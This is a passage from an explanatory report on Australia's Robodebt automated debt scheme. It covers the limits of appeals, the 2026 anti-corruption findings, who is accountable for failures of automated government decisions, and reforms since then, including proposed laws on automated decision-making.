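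Appeal success rates elsewhere range from 92% for Michigan's fraud findings to a reported 1% for South Africa's relief grant. Neither figure measures how accurate the original decisions were, because success also depends on who appeals and what evidence they can submit.

A low appeal rate doesn't show that an agency's decisions are accurate. Suppose two agencies each refuse 10,000 people. The first is wrong about 100 of them, and 20% of those appeal. The second is wrong about 2,000, and only 1% of those appeal. Each agency receives 20 justified appeals, although the second has made 20 times as many mistakes.

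Australians had good reasons not to appeal. Before reaching the tribunal, they had to go through two reviews inside the department, one of which the law had never required. The department also avoided or delayed making the formal decision a person needed to appeal. Someone who couldn't find her old payslips may well have assumed the debt was real.

Even when people won, the government could limit the effect on the scheme. The tribunal heard these cases in private and didn't publish its reasons. The government appealed none of its 210 or so losses, because a higher ruling would have been public and could have invalidated the whole scheme.

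### Can appeals replace prior review?

Robodebt raised about 20,000 debts a week, as many as staff had previously raised in a year. If one in 2,000 of those debts reached the tribunal, it would receive ten appeals a week. So few appeals cannot replace checking each debt before the government collects it.

Appeals may be enough for decisions that do little harm while people wait. If an agency keeps paying a claimant until her appeal ends, the agency bears the cost of the delay and she can still pay her rent. She also needs to know that she can appeal, to submit new evidence, and to reach someone who can change the result.

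Some newer Australian tools may not meet these conditions. According to an opinion piece in The New Daily (2026), a reviewer, even at the tribunal, can only order another assessment, and the system then decides again. If the fault is in the program and the facts haven't changed, the result will be the same, so this isn't human review in any useful sense.

### Who answers for a failure

Compensation helps victims, but the government pays it with public money. Santow and Sacher (2026) put the cost to taxpayers of addressing Robodebt at about A$2 billion. Holding individuals responsible has proved much harder than compensating victims.

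The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate. According to Curtis in *National Anti-Corruption Commission drops investigation into six robodebt bureaucrats*, the anti-corruption commission said it couldn't impose sanctions. It began an investigation in April 2025 and questioned more than 40 witnesses, including all six people referred.

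In March 2026 the commission found that two of them, Wilson and Mark Withnell, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell had intentionally misled officials at the Department of Social Services in 2015 while the proposal for Cabinet was being prepared. The commission didn't refer either of them to prosecutors, because key admissions they had made to it can't be used in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was too weak.

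The commission cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, the former head of the Department of Human Services, according to the welfare organisation ACOSS (2026). SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reported that the commission attributed Morrison's failure to realise that the advice was misleading to shortcomings in the departments. The Royal Commission had been harsher about him, but it was examining whether he had done his job properly, not whether he was corrupt.

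Both findings of corruption concern misleading other officials, and neither holds anyone responsible for the false debts themselves. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* reports that the investigations the Royal Commission recommended, including one by the federal police, are now complete.

Each of the people who might answer for a failure like this has a different defence:

- **The caseworker** is the easiest to blame because her name is on the decision, but she may be a moral crumple zone who had little control over the software. An employer can discipline her for ignoring evidence. It is hard to justify disciplining her for following a faulty instruction.
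- **The agency head** decides how much testing and staff a system gets, and can stop it. This makes her the most reasonable person to hold responsible for errors that continue after tribunals have pointed them out. She can say that subordinates kept the problem from her.
- **The minister** answers to Parliament and voters, and can blame the department's advice. An election may come years after the decision and turn on something else.
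- **The vendor** answers to the agency under its contract. A claimant could also try suing the developer, but she would need evidence of wrongdoing. For Avola, de Troya and colleagues think that even an ombudsman might struggle to assemble it, because nobody has recorded the error rate.

An agency could weaken some of these defences before it starts using a system. It could name a senior official who must approve the test results, receive regular error figures and tribunal rulings, and stop the system if errors exceed a published limit. An agency head who had signed for the error figures every three months could hardly claim later that she had not been told about them. A contract could also require the vendor to give auditors access and pay for corrections.

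### Australian reforms since Robodebt

Australia has made it harder to hide a general fault when people appeal their cases individually. In October 2024, a new Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the country's previous tribunal. Its president can refer a general problem to ministers, department heads and a revived Administrative Review Council, and the agency must report within three months on what it has done. But the tribunal can't force the agency to fix the problem.

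The first referral, in December 2024, concerned how the benefits department had assigned people's earnings to particular fortnights. The department had already suspended recovery of the affected debts after a tribunal ruling, a much better response than it had made to the Robodebt rulings. The council decided not to hold an inquiry.

The tribunal can also publish important decisions without naming the claimant. It had completed 4,358 social security cases by the end of June 2025, but had published 104 social security decisions by the end of July. Unlike the old tribunal, it holds even second-level benefit hearings in private, so the public relies on it to publish its decisions.

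From 10 December 2026, Australian privacy law will require privacy policies to disclose when software uses personal information to make decisions that significantly affect people, or to do something closely related to making them. An agency will have to disclose that it uses such software, but not how the software works. The government also rejected the Royal Commission's call to end the automatic secrecy of Cabinet documents, so the details of another Robodebt could stay hidden in them.

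The main gap is the lack of a general law on automated decisions. The Royal Commission recommended in 2023 that the government consider one, along with a body to audit such systems. The government promised to consider both, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*, and consulted the public in late 2024. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported that in July 2026 the government gave the Attorney-General the job of developing a framework.

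Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced her own bill in September 2026. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026) says the bill would make transparency, human oversight and review rights compulsory across federal services. It would also give people the power to override a computer's decision, according to an article on her website (Kate Chaney MP, 2026). That article says the government is unlikely to support the bill because it is developing its own safeguards.

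The government has meanwhile proposed more automation. In June 2026, Santow and Sacher, one of them a former Human Rights Commissioner, criticised a disability insurance bill for allowing automated decisions with very few safeguards. They want the bill to specify which decisions are safe to automate and provide for effective oversight and review.
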